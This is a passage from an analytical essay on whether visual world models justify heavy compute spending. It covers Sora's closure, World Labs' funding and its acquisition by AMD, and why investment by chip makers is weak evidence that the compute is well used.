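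The second explanation fits the evidence on visual models better, since their error was still falling at the largest budgets researchers tried. A settled recipe might not close the gap, though, because better designs such as *Chimera* also lower the compute needed for a given quality. The closure of Sora also shows that a company may move a working product's chips to coding, however well the product's model scales. General AI companies in 2026 need revenue or research progress from each chip-hour, and video was losing on that measure.

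Ethan He suggested that coding models may even have intensified competition for chips. Researchers who once spent weeks writing the code for an experiment can now get it in hours, and then want to run it immediately.

### Who has money in the claim

World Labs raised $230 million in 2024 and another $1 billion in February 2026. Singh (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* that the design software company Autodesk put in $200 million of the second round, and that the chip makers AMD and Nvidia also invested. In January, Bloomberg had reported talks at a valuation of about $5 billion. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* that AMD agreed in September to buy the company for that amount in shares. By 8 December, World Labs described itself as part of AMD. Li was to become AMD's chief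 scientist, with Johnson and Mildenhall helping her lead the team.

When World Labs announced the sale, it said it had been working with AMD since 2025 on training and running models on AMD's chips. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* describes the start-up expanding its computing on AMD's Instinct line. World Labs could therefore spend some of AMD's investment on AMD's own products.

Yann LeCun also has a stake, because after leaving Meta he launched AMI Labs, a start-up that builds world models, in March 2026. His preferred method discards unpredictable detail, so his company's success would not depend on visual data using as much compute as possible. Nvidia has built its own world models and works with Wayve, a self-driving company.

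The claim about visual data may still be true, and people who believe it would naturally start or fund such companies. But a chip maker profits from models that need a lot of compute even if a method that needs less would work as well, so investment by AMD and Nvidia is weak evidence that the compute is well used. Autodesk's $200 million investment is somewhat better evidence that the results are useful, because the company sells design software, not chips, and needs 3D scenes its customers can work with.
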